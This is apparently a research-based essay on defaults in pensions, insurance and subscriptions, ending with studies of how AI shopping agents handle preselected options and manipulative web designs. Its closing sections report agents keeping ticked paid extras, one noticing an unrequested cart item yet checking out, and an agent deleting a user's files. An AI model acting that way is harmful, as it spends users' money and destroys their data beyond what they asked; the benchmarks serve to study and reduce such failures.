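There is little independent evidence. ASIC has reviewed whether default insurance offers good value and how funds wrote to members about the changes, but neither review measured who lost cover or what happened to them. The Productivity Commission recommended an independent inquiry into default insurance within four years of its 2018 report, but the inquiry does not appear to have taken place. The government does not seem to have replied publicly to ASFA's figures.

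Some of ASFA's proposals would bring back more of the old problem than others. One would insure new full-time employees by default without waiting for their balance to reach $6,000. Where stapling works, this would rarely create duplicate cover, and the Productivity Commission's main reason for the $6,000 minimum is now weaker. Another would lower the minimum age for default cover from 25 to 21, which would help young parents but would also charge many people who have no dependants.

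The riskiest proposal is to keep insuring inactive accounts until the member decides to stop. Premiums would resume on forgotten accounts too large for automatic transfer to the ATO, and their owners are the people least likely to answer a letter. ASFA's suggested alternative would still end cover automatically on inactive accounts below about $40,000, but someone with a forgotten $50,000 account could keep paying for a second policy for years.

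## Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions

Under automatic enrolment, employees are put into a workplace pension unless they opt out. Its effects are easier to measure than those of Australia's insurance default, because employers have often introduced it on a fixed date and only for new staff. Researchers can compare people who joined the same company a few months apart, some under opt-in enrolment and some under opt-out.

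Much of this research concerns the American 401(k), a retirement account that an employer sets up and workers pay into from their wages. Employers often add a matching contribution, such as 50 cents for every dollar the worker saves, up to a limit.

### The jump in participation

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its employees had to ask to join the 401(k). From then on, the company enrolled all new employees at 3% of pay and put their contributions in a money market fund, a low-risk investment similar to a savings account. These employees could opt out or change the rate or fund at any time.

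After 3 to 15 months, 37% of people hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. Differences between groups also shrank. Participation rose from 22% to 81% among black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees.

The company had dropped a one-year waiting period on the same date, which could have explained part of the jump. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing two groups that had to opt in, only one of which had faced the full wait. After 15 to 27 months, about 49% of each group had joined, so the waiting period probably made little difference.

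The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with about 10% of other participants. Some had joined only because of the default, but others, about 12% of the new employees by Madrian and Shea's estimate, would have joined anyway and saved at a different rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Participation more than doubled, but average saving across all employees, counting non-participants as saving nothing, rose by only about 40%, from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

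About 71% of the automatically enrolled participants had kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen. The share on both defaults fell slowly, from 92% at the start to 57% after 15 months. Hardly anyone left the plan after the first month.

Some employees seem to have taken the default fund as advice. People hired under the old rules had to pick a fund themselves, but those of them who joined the plan after the change were more likely to pick the default money market fund than those who had joined before it.

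Madrian and Shea then simulated 20 years of saving, assuming that participants never changed their rate or fund. Average balances under the old opt-in rules overtook those under automatic enrolment by the fourth year, because the people who opted in saved more and held more shares. For savers at the 25th percentile, automatic enrolment stayed ahead until year 19. The simulation was a worst case, since real employees gradually change their settings.

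### What was left after people changed jobs

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed workers for longer and counted withdrawals as well as contributions. It compared 62,430 people hired at nine US firms in the year after a new default with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four firms introduced only automatic enrolment. Two that already had it added automatic increases, which raise a worker's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the worker refuses. Three introduced both at once.

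For each worker, Choi and colleagues calculated the steady saving rate that would have produced the amount left in the retirement system when the worker quit. Suppose someone earning $40,000 saves 3% of pay, receives an employer match worth another 1.5% and leaves after two years. At 5% annual growth, the account holds about $3,770. Many employers let workers keep the match only after several years, so this worker loses a third of the balance on leaving. If they then take half of the rest in cash, about $1,260 remains. Saving 1.5% of pay, with no match and no withdrawals, would have produced the same amount, so the apparent saving rate of 4.5% counts as 1.5%.

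In symbols, if b is the remaining balance as a share of yearly pay, T is the number of months worked and g = 1.05^(1/12) is monthly growth, the equivalent rate is

c = 12b(g − 1)/(g^T − 1).

The table shows how the estimated effect shrinks as each row adds another part of workers' real behaviour. All figures are percentages of pay.

| What the estimate takes into account | Automatic enrolment | Automatic increases | Both |
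|---|---|---|---|
| First-year saving, if 85% accept increases | n/a | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| First-year saving, with actual acceptance of increases | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Saving over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Matching money lost by leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Averaged over the nine firms, the effect falls from 2.6% of pay to 0.6%.

Part of the fall occurs because more of the workers who have to opt in do so over time. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* gives an example where participation without automatic enrolment rose from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months. Workers also refused automatic increases more often than earlier research had suggested. In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third.

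Withdrawals account for the largest drop in the automatic enrolment column. Between 43% and 90% of new employees left their firm within five years, and on average they cashed out 42% of their balances. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send a cheque without the worker's consent, and almost all the money in these accounts left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the workers it brought in lost a larger share of their savings this way.

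Nine firms are a small sample, and the final estimates for the four that introduced only automatic enrolment range from 0.08% to 1.37% of pay. Acceptance of automatic increases was also unusually low in this sample. At the acceptance rates of about 60% that the investment company Vanguard reports, the effect would be 0.9% for increases alone and 1.1% for both policies together, still far below the early estimates. *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) also found a modest long-run gain. Eight years after hire, balances were higher by 4% to 5% of first-year pay, or about $1,600 to $2,000 for someone who started on $40,000.

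A gain of 0.6% of pay is still worth having. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, it was about a fifth of what earlier recruits were saving. The money people withdrew may also have been useful to them, since someone between jobs may need it for rent. Choi and colleagues did not try to estimate whether workers ended up better off.

### Do enrolled workers borrow more?

A pension balance can grow while the rest of a household's finances get worse. Someone whose take-home pay falls by 3% may keep spending as before and put the difference on a credit card.

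The best evidence comes from Britain, which required employers to introduce automatic enrolment on staggered dates. For firms with 2 to 29 employees, the regulator set deadlines between June 2015 and April 2017 using the last two digits of each firm's payroll tax number, so the timing was effectively random. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) linked pension records to credit files and compared workers enrolled earlier with those enrolled later.

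Beshears and colleagues estimate in their revised figures that each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to a worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. Over the 41 months they studied, that comes to roughly £1,350 to £1,600 of pension savings and £290 of debt. The extra debt offset about a fifth of the new savings, and about half of what workers themselves paid in, because much of the pension money came from employers.

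Mortgage balances rose by a further £120 a month, which is harder to interpret because a mortgage usually pays for a home. Enrolled workers were less likely to default on loans, and their credit scores rose slightly. They may have been sensibly spending some of the employer's contribution early, or they may not have noticed that their pay had fallen. The study could not determine which.

In the United States, *Borrowing to Save?* (2022) examined civilian employees of the Army. Four years after hire, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1% of annual salary, with no significant change in debt excluding car loans and first mortgages. But the sample was much smaller than the British study's, and Beshears and colleagues could not rule out an increase in this debt equal to 28% of the added contributions, so the two studies are compatible.

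### Making people choose

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a financial services company that had used active choice without intending to. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k). About 95% returned it, probably because it came with legally required tax and employment forms. The company then replaced the form with a phone number employees could call to enrol, which made the plan opt-in.

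Three months after hire, 69% of employees who received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those given the phone number. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. People who filled in the form chose roughly the savings rates that similar employees reached about 30 months later under opt-in enrolment. Their choices were no more erratic, so the deadline does not seem to have made them careless.

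In this natural experiment, the company also added investment funds and let employees borrow from their accounts at the same time, which probably made the plan more attractive to the later group. If so, the true effect of the form was larger than the measured one. Carroll and colleagues could not separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing paper with a phone call. The company also did not enrol the few people who failed to return the form, so the form still had a hidden default.

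### When a default is better than a question

Carroll and colleagues also built a model to work out when an employer should require workers to choose a savings rate. Each worker has an ideal rate s and starts at a default rate d. In each period at the default, the worker loses L = κ(s − d)², where κ sets the scale, so doubling the distance from the ideal quadruples the loss. Changing the rate takes effort, and the amount varies from period to period. The worker can wait for a convenient moment, but may keep putting off the change because effort today feels more important than savings later.

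Let P be the chance that the worker makes the change in any given period, and A the average effort it takes when they do. With probability P they pay A and are finished. Otherwise they lose L and face the same decision again. The total expected cost φ is therefore

φ = PA + (1 − P)(L + φ), which gives φ = A + L(1 − P)/P.

The fraction (1 − P)/P is the average number of periods the worker delays. A larger L increases the loss from each period of delay, but it also raises P because the worker has more reason to act. For people who procrastinate, a moderately bad default can cause a larger total loss than a terrible one, because they fix the terrible one at once but keep the moderately bad one for years.

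If people have similar needs and don't procrastinate much, the best default is near the middle of what they want. Most can keep it, and the rest can change it when convenient. If people procrastinate badly, requiring them to choose is better, even when their needs differ only slightly. If their needs vary widely but they procrastinate little, the best default in the model is at one end of the range, such as saving nothing, because people who want something very different will then act quickly.

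Carroll and colleagues assume in their model that workers know better than their employer what suits them. They think this is reasonable for savings rates, which depend on circumstances such as children, debts and a partner's income. It is less reasonable for investments, where many people choose poorly and a cheap, diversified fund suits most of them. They suggest asking workers how much they want to save while keeping a default fund.

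Suppose the couple with the printer ask their agent to order a phone, and the shop offers insurance at $9 a month. Whether they need it depends on their savings and on whether their home insurance already covers phones, which the agent may not know. They are also likely to put off cancelling something that costs $9. If they have a 5% chance of cancelling each month, they will take 19 months on average and pay $171 for insurance they don't need. A mistaken $60-a-month contract would cost them only $60 on average if they had a 50% chance of cancelling it each month. The agent should therefore ask about the insurance before buying it.

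The agent does not need to ask whether to turn on the phone's screen lock, because nearly everyone wants one and the agent knows enough to set it up. With better information, it might not need to ask about insurance either. If it can read the couple's home policy and sees that it covers phones, it can decline the phone insurance and tell them why. Limiting questions matters more for an agent than for the employer in Carroll's study, because the employer asked only once.

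### Britain's small pension pots

American workers often cash out a small pension when they change jobs, but British workers generally can't, so their money stays behind in what the industry calls a small pot. The next employer enrols them again, often with a different provider, much as Australian employers did before accounts began to follow workers.

Low contributions in the early years helped keep pots small. In 2015–16, the minimum total contribution was 2% of earnings above £5,824. Someone earning £20,000 would have built up about £284 a year, before investment growth, and needed three and a half years to reach £1,000. At the 8% minimum that has applied since 2019, reaching £1,000 would take less than 11 months with the same earnings threshold. People who leave a job within a few months can still leave a small pot behind.

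Which?'s *Pension Schemes Bill becomes law* refers to millions of tiny, forgotten pension pots. Such pots are expensive to run and poor value for savers, according to Professional Pensions' *SPP*. In a hypothetical case, a provider that charges 0.5% a year on a £500 pot collects £2.50. If the pot costs £15 a year to administer, the provider has to recover the other £12.50 from customers with larger pensions or absorb the loss.

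Under the Pension Schemes Act 2026, dormant pots of £1,000 or less in default arrangements will automatically move to an authorised "consolidator", a pension scheme approved to collect them. Which?'s *New rules for pension pots worth under £1,000* explains that savers will not have to give permission but can opt out or combine the money in a plan they choose. Parliament is therefore using one opt-out default to deal with the small pots left by another, automatic enrolment.

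The Act is mainly a framework of powers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*, and leaves the details to regulations. Lawyers' summaries differ on when a pot counts as dormant. CMS's *The Pension Schemes Act 2026 for FCA-regulated pension providers and other firms* gives 36 months without contributions, while Mondaq's *Pension Schemes Act 2026* gives 12, the period in the government's earlier proposal. A shorter period would clear pots sooner but catch more people who are only taking a break from work. Under either definition, a new employer could still open another pot.

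### Which measure of a default counts

Enrolment is the easiest result to measure and the quickest to appear, but it mostly shows how many people did not opt out. Persistence is harder to interpret because payroll records look the same whether a worker who still saves 3% after five years is content with that rate or has never looked at it.

The most useful measure compares what people hold years later, after withdrawals and new debts, with the holdings of similar people who did not face the default. This takes years to collect and needs a comparison group, which few companies have a reason to keep. It also cannot show whether people would choose the same holdings today, so someone has to ask them, preferably with a list of everything they hold and what it costs.

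## Subscriptions that renew until cancelled

When a subscription renews by default, the money goes to the seller, who also designed the default, whereas the savings from an employer's default pension enrolment belong to the worker. These renewals rely on a negative option, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any term under which a seller treats silence, or a failure to act, as agreement to pay. AELP (2026), a US advocacy group, lists the main forms as plans that renew automatically, free trials that turn into paid subscriptions, and plans that continue until the customer cancels.

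Suppose the couple with the printer ask their agent to turn a box of old letters into searchable files. The agent starts a free one-month trial of a scanning service, which requires a card number, and finishes the job in a day. When the trial ends, the service starts charging $12 a month. The agent has no reason to return to a finished task, and the couple may not know the service exists. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent from signing up, because the trial was free.

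### What happens when a payment card changes

Researchers can't tell how many people pay for subscriptions they no longer want unless something makes customers decide again. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or goes missing, the new one has a different expiry date and security code, which customers usually have to give to each subscription service. If they do nothing, they lose the subscription instead of keeping it.

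Einav and colleagues used records from a large US card network for 2017 to 2021 to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. All were on accounts that received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points on average. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month for two months. The data did not show the exact replacement date, so the drop in the month of replacement was probably larger.

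Purchases of groceries and petrol on the same accounts soon returned to their earlier level, which suggests that people kept using the accounts and let the subscriptions lapse rather than moving them to another card. A Danish competition authority study cited by Einav and colleagues similarly found that subscribers were 70% more likely to cancel after a payment failed.

### How much sellers earn from inattention

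To estimate what this is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues built a model of a subscriber's decisions. Let v be what the service is worth to a customer in a given month, minus its price. It starts above zero, since otherwise the customer would not have signed up, and then changes from month to month:

v_t = ρv_{t−1} + ε_t.

Here ε_t is a random change, and ρ sets how much of last month's value carries over. An attentive customer cancels as soon as v falls below zero. In an ordinary month, each customer has a probability λ of thinking about the subscription. When the card changes, everyone has to think about it, so this probability rises to 1. A service that loses few customers in ordinary months but many when cards change must therefore have a low λ.

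The average estimate of λ was 0.18. A customer with that chance of checking each month pays, on average, for (1 − 0.18)/0.18, or about 4.6, unwanted months before noticing, assuming the service doesn't become worthwhile again. The table compares three of the services with the average.

| Service | Chance of checking each month (λ) | Months paid, as estimated | Months paid if always attentive | Extra revenue from inattention |
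|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.18 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| G | 0.50 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |
| I | 0.045 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% |
| Average of all ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% |

The figures in months cover only customers who would cancel within ten years if they paid attention. The revenue column also includes those who would never cancel, and it gives less weight to later payments, so its percentages are smaller than the months alone would imply. Customers of service B checked about as often as the average, but the service gained far more from their inattention because most of them had barely wanted it when they signed up.

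The same data also fit another explanation, that customers know what they are paying for but find cancelling too much effort. Under that explanation, inertia raises revenue by 120% on average. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause but could not separate the two. Under either explanation, the effect was stronger among people who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

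These estimates may be too high because they assume that customers who leave never come back, although about 20% of accounts that dropped a service for two months or more returned during the study. They also assume that prices and sign-ups would stay the same if forgetting became less profitable. Einav and colleagues point to a European newspaper experiment in which fewer people subscribed when the offer renewed automatically, so some customers expect to forget and stay away. An agent that signs up without this caution would remove one limit on new commitments.

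### What the card data imply for the ending rate

In the accumulation model, subscriptions that last 34 months on average correspond to a yearly ending rate of h = 12/34, or about 0.35. If customers were always attentive, the average would be 13.2 months and h would be about 0.91. A household that starts six subscriptions a year would then eventually hold

6/0.35 ≈ 17 subscriptions when inattentive, and 6/0.91 ≈ 6.6 when attentive.

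At $8 a month each, the difference costs about $1,000 a year. It also means roughly 60% of the months people paid for came after an attentive customer would have left. This is somewhat worse than the invented example, in which half of the couple's commitments had become useless, although some customers may have started to value the service again before cancelling.

### The Amazon Prime case

Amazon Prime is a membership that costs $139 a year in the United States and includes faster delivery and video streaming. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel.

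The FTC alleged that shoppers often had trouble finding the option to buy without joining, and that some checkout buttons did not make clear that pressing them also started a membership. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023), the complaint also described "free trial" offers that did not disclose that a full-price membership would begin after the first month.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Courthouse News reported that cancelling took six clicks across four pages with 15 options, and that Amazon offered discounts along the way to those who stayed. Amazon called this process Iliad, after Homer's long poem. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) accused senior managers of slowing or rejecting simpler designs because those designs would hurt profits. Amazon simplified the process for at least some subscribers shortly before the FTC sued.

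ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, called the complaint "weak tea" and objected that four extra clicks did not amount to illegal manipulation. The number of clicks is weak evidence on its own, particularly if most unwanted memberships continue because people forget them and never try to cancel. The allegations about enrolment are harder to dismiss. The FTC also quoted internal documents in which Amazon staff called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

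Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting billing details before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations and maintained that it had always followed the law.

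The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025) also changed how Amazon may sell Prime. Amazon must

- disclose the price, the renewal terms and how to cancel before it takes billing details
- obtain express consent to the negative option itself
- provide a clear button for declining, which cannot read "no thanks, I don't want free shipping"
- let customers cancel through the medium they used to join, without difficulty, cost or confusion.

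The order also treated low usage as a sign that customers had been paying for a membership they did not want. Customers who had joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period would automatically get back up to $51. Others, who had used up to ten, had to submit a claim.

A later revision raised the limits to 20 benefits and $200. It also made the new payments automatic, according to AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200*. The original order had let Amazon keep any money left over, so customers who ignored a claim form could have lost their refund through inaction, much as they had acquired the membership. Amazon had paid more than $845 million by September 2026, and the FTC expects payments to continue until April 2027.

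### Subscription rules in the United States

The order applies only to Amazon's Prime subscriptions. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have made cancelling easier across the economy. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before it took effect, because the FTC had not published a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. By April 2026 the FTC was collecting comments on a possible new rule. If it adopts one, that rule will replace the main sales and cancellation terms in the Amazon order.

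New York City proposed its own rule on 8 April 2026, according to Truth in Advertising's *Proposed "Click-to-Cancel" Rule* (2026). Bode, a technology writer who strongly supports such rules, reported in July that the city had passed it.

The FTC can still sue under existing law. In June 2026 it filed a complaint against Genesis Tech, whose products include fitness and astrology apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes an alleged pattern in which a personality quiz led to a payment form, a $1.99 charge turned into $45 a month, and cancelling was difficult. A court temporarily halted the business at the FTC's request. Such cases can stop a seller and recover money, but usually only after many customers have paid.

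### Britain's reminders, and whether they will work

Britain has chosen general rules, set out in the subscription part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the law firm Bristows expects to take effect in spring 2027. Sellers will have to give clear information before a contract starts and send reminders before it renews, generally at least every six months. Customers will have 14 days to cancel after signing up, and another 14 days when a free or discounted trial turns into a full-price subscription or a contract renews for a year or more.

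The second cooling-off period would help the couple with the scanning service if someone sees the notice. If the seller sends it to an email address that the agent manages, the agent has to recognise that the couple should read it.

Strulov-Shlain argues in *Discussion* that whether a remedy reduces unwanted payments depends on why people fail to cancel, and this applies to reminders. Einav and colleagues simulated a stricter rule, under which a subscription ends every six months unless the customer renews it, but they did not test reminders. In the simulation, the rule cut the extra revenue from inertia by 45% if the cause was inattention and by 48% if it was the effort of cancelling.

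A reminder is weaker because a customer who ignores it keeps paying. In the inattention model, a six-monthly reminder could match the stricter rule only if everyone read it, so a 45% reduction is about the most it could achieve. If the problem is the effort of cancelling, a reminder would achieve nothing, since customers already know they are paying. The pension industry has complained that many Australians never read letters about their insurance, which suggests that the real effect would be well below 45%.

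### Agents that cancel subscriptions

An agent could address both causes, because it can check subscriptions every month without getting bored and work through a cancellation process that a person would abandon. This is the best reason to doubt that agents will leave people with more unwanted commitments.

Based on the card data, if such an agent cancelled each subscription as soon as the couple stopped valuing it, subscriptions would last 13.2 months on average instead of 34. The agent could then start about 15 subscriptions a year, rather than six, before the couple held more than the 17 they would otherwise accumulate, and they would want nearly all of the ones they held.

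Several companies now offer agents that help users cancel subscriptions. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, can search a user's bank and card records for recurring payments, identify unused services and help cancel them. Rowan, from the budgeting company Rocket Money, texts customers when it finds a possible saving and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Bring Subscription Management Into Their Apps* (2026) reports that banks and card networks are adding their own controls.

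There is little evidence of results. *구독 끊고 예금도 옮긴다"⋯AI가 바꾸는 '돈 관리'* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on CNBC's coverage, gives figures from ScribeUp, which sells AI-based subscription management. Its users' cancellation requests rose by about 80% in a year, and the subscriptions they cancelled cost $17.39 a month on average. Requests to cancel health and fitness subscriptions reached 3.8 times the previous year's level, and those for video streaming 2.2 times. But the report does not give the change in ScribeUp's number of users, so requests may have risen because the company had more customers.

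Cancelling an unwanted subscription also saves less than a full year's price if the customer would eventually have noticed the charge anyway. A subscription at $17.39 a month costs $209 a year, but if the customer had an 18% chance of noticing it each month, an agent that caught it at once would save only about $80. Some of that saving may go to the agent's provider, since several services that find unwanted subscriptions charge a subscription fee themselves.

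The agent also needs access to bank records and often email. Bisaha (2026) points out in *AI agents can save you money* that users give up privacy to companies with a mixed record of handling personal data. If the access continues after the first search for savings, it becomes another standing permission that the user may forget.

### How sellers respond

PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes a shift by some sellers towards charging for each use, often a few cents, with new payment systems that let an agent buy a single use of a service. Paying per use would prevent forgotten renewals, but the user would still have to keep track of the agent's permission to make these purchases.

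Other sellers may try to keep agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, arguing that its shopping tool Comet broke Amazon's terms of use by finding and buying items for customers. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court paused it in March 2026, so Comet can keep operating on the site while the case continues. The dispute is about buying, but a seller that can exclude shopping agents could presumably also exclude agents that cancel subscriptions.

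Sellers that depend on forgotten subscriptions might also raise prices for their remaining customers, or close, if agents cancelled most of those subscriptions. For service B, inattentive customers more than tripled revenue. Consumers could therefore save less in total than the sum of the cancelled charges, though the risk of higher prices or closures is not a good reason to keep charging people for things they don't want.

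### Cancelling something the user wanted

An agent usually has to infer from low usage that a subscription is unwanted. This works fairly well for video streaming but badly for backup storage, roadside assistance or insurance, which people may value for years without using. Australia's rule on inactive pension accounts had the same weakness, since some of the accounts held a family's only life insurance.

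The evidence an agent needs before cancelling without asking depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the couple no longer want a subscription, W the money wasted if it continues, and L the loss if the agent cancels it wrongly. Cancelling is worthwhile on average if pW > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L/(L + W).

Suppose an unwanted $8-a-month subscription would run for another 4.6 months, wasting about $37. If it is a streaming service that the couple can restart with $5 worth of effort, the agent needs to be only about 12% sure they don't want it before cancelling. If it is a storage plan and cancelling could delete scans worth $500 to them, the agent needs to be about 93% sure.

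There is a realistic risk that an agent will delete something by mistake. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who said an agent built with the software OpenClaw deleted files from her computer. The UK financial regulator's Mills Review, which Bristows cites, warns that consumers may find it hard to undo decisions an agent made without a human check.

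Muse asks for approval only before more sensitive actions, so that users don't approve requests out of habit. Users can also let it read information from a service without letting it change anything. For the couple, the agent could cancel the streaming service and tell them afterwards, but ask separately about the storage plan and tell them how many scans they would lose.

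## Shopping agents and options ticked in advance

If agents declined unwanted subscriptions at the checkout, they would have fewer to cancel later. Researchers have tested whether agents do this by sending them through shops with preselected products, paid extras and permissions. The agents usually left these options selected at least as often as people did.

### Two products, one already selected

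Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery. Each agent received the same request from a user planning a meal for friends. It had to choose which of two products it preferred in each of six categories, such as coffee and pasta, for a total of 21,600 choices across all agents. It could change its choices on a summary page before confirming them.

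A third of the agents saw neutral pages. Another third saw pages with one product in each category already selected. The rest saw a "social nudge", a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues varied which product they promoted. This cancelled out any preferences the models had among the products, so an agent that ignored the page design would choose the promoted product half the time.

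They also varied the amount of reasoning, the step-by-step text a model generates before acting. With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time, or in about 5.5 of the six categories instead of three. With reasoning set to high, they kept it 86% of the time. The table gives the estimated percentage of choices that went to the promoted product for each of the six models, a larger "flagship" and a smaller version from each of three companies.

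| Model | Preselected, no reasoning | Preselected, high reasoning | Social nudge, no reasoning | Social nudge, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (flagship) | 84 | 73 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89 | 88 | 91 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (flagship) | 84 | 48 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 | 88 | 83 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (flagship) | 92 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

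These estimates come from separate regressions for each model, so their averages differ a little from the overall figures.

Reasoning weakened the default mainly in two of the flagship models. The default's effect disappeared in Gemini 3.5 Flash but hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning raised the social nudge's overall success rate from 96% to 98%, mostly because of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted this increase, since a model that reasons more also gives more weight to the information on the page.

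Following the satisfaction label may have been sensible, since the user had expressed no preferences and other customers' ratings are some evidence of quality. A tick is no evidence of quality, but keeping the ticked product did no obvious harm, because the user needed one of the two anyway. The experiment measures how easily a page can influence an agent, not how much the user loses. It does suggest that agents are easier to influence than people, because human shoppers responded less to both nudges in the earlier experiment that Halimeh and colleagues copied.

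### When accepting a default pays

Older models also accepted defaults readily. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that researchers had previously given to people. Players choose between baskets containing hidden quantities of prizes, and each type of prize is worth a different number of points. They can pay to reveal quantities before choosing. In half the rounds, they can instead accept a default basket.

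People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time when the game offered it, compared with 51% when it did not. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

Accepting the default usually raised a player's score. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, which tended to be a good choice, and accepting it avoided the points deducted for looking. GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 143 points, less than the 150 a player would earn by choosing at random, to 180 out of a possible 184. People's scores rose from 161 to 175.

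However, a model that always accepts the default does well only if whoever set it chose well. The game's designers picked a basket that would suit most players, whereas the shop that preselects an $8 ink subscription for the couple with the printer is choosing partly for its own benefit.

### Paid extras on real shopping sites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 55 live websites, including those of retailers, restaurants and travel companies. Its 313 tasks covered nine types of "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure people into choices they didn't intend. A browser extension inserted these designs as each page loaded. Guo and colleagues also gave a sample of the tasks to 29 people, who thought they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Afterwards, 25 of them believed the designs belonged to the websites.

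In one example, the page offered an annual plan called "Refresh+" for $99.99. The plan was already selected, and a shopper could avoid the charge only by switching to the "No, thanks" option beside it.

The table shows how often people and agents avoided preselected options, and how often they avoided all nine types of design. Browser Use is open-source software that lets a language model operate a web browser.

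| Shopper | Avoided preselection | Avoided all designs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44.1% | 67.5% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 36.7% | 68.3% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 66.0% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (GPT-4o) | 24.1% | 63.7% |
| Anthropic's Computer Use (Claude Sonnet 4) | 18.8% | 62.4% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 63.8% |

On average, the agents accepted the preselected option about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Each figure for preselection rests on only about 30 attempts, and no agent differed significantly from people on this design. The safest conclusion is that both groups accepted the option more often than not.

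People and agents both did much better against designs that demand a response. For example, they avoided buttons with guilt-inducing wording at least 83% of the time. Several participants said they dismissed such designs by reflex. That reflex doesn't help with a box ticked in advance, because the shopper has to notice the box and then untick it.

Agents sometimes notice a problem but fail to correct it. Tang and colleagues built a site that added an unrequested item to the shopping cart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recorded that the cart contained a duplicate but went ahead to the checkout. Of the people who did this task without an agent, 70% avoided the extra purchase. Tang and colleagues concluded that agents prioritize finishing the task and neglect corrections that would take more steps.

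### Why the gap between people and agents is smaller for defaults

A larger test appears to show agents doing far worse than people. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) set 700 tasks, 600 on websites they had generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones, and recruited 200 people for comparison. On the generated sites, manipulative designs worked on people in 31% of attempts and on the six agents in 60% to 79%. Without those designs, the agents completed nearly every task, so the tasks themselves were not too hard for them.

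The gap is much smaller for the category closest to defaults, which Cuvin and colleagues call "sneaking". It covers hidden fees, items added without a request and preselected extras. For example, an agent fails if it is asked to buy a bouquet and also buys a vase that the shop added to the order. These designs worked on people 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent using OpenAI's o3, 62.5% for one using GPT-5 and 86.2% for one using Claude Sonnet 4.

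People's lower overall failure rate therefore comes more from how they handle other designs than from how they handle ticked boxes. Claims about popularity, for instance, misled people 18% of the time and agents between 60% and 94% of the time. Someone who delegates a purchase loses the protection of their own judgement, which is good against fake reviews but weak against ticked boxes.

### Larger models and more reasoning

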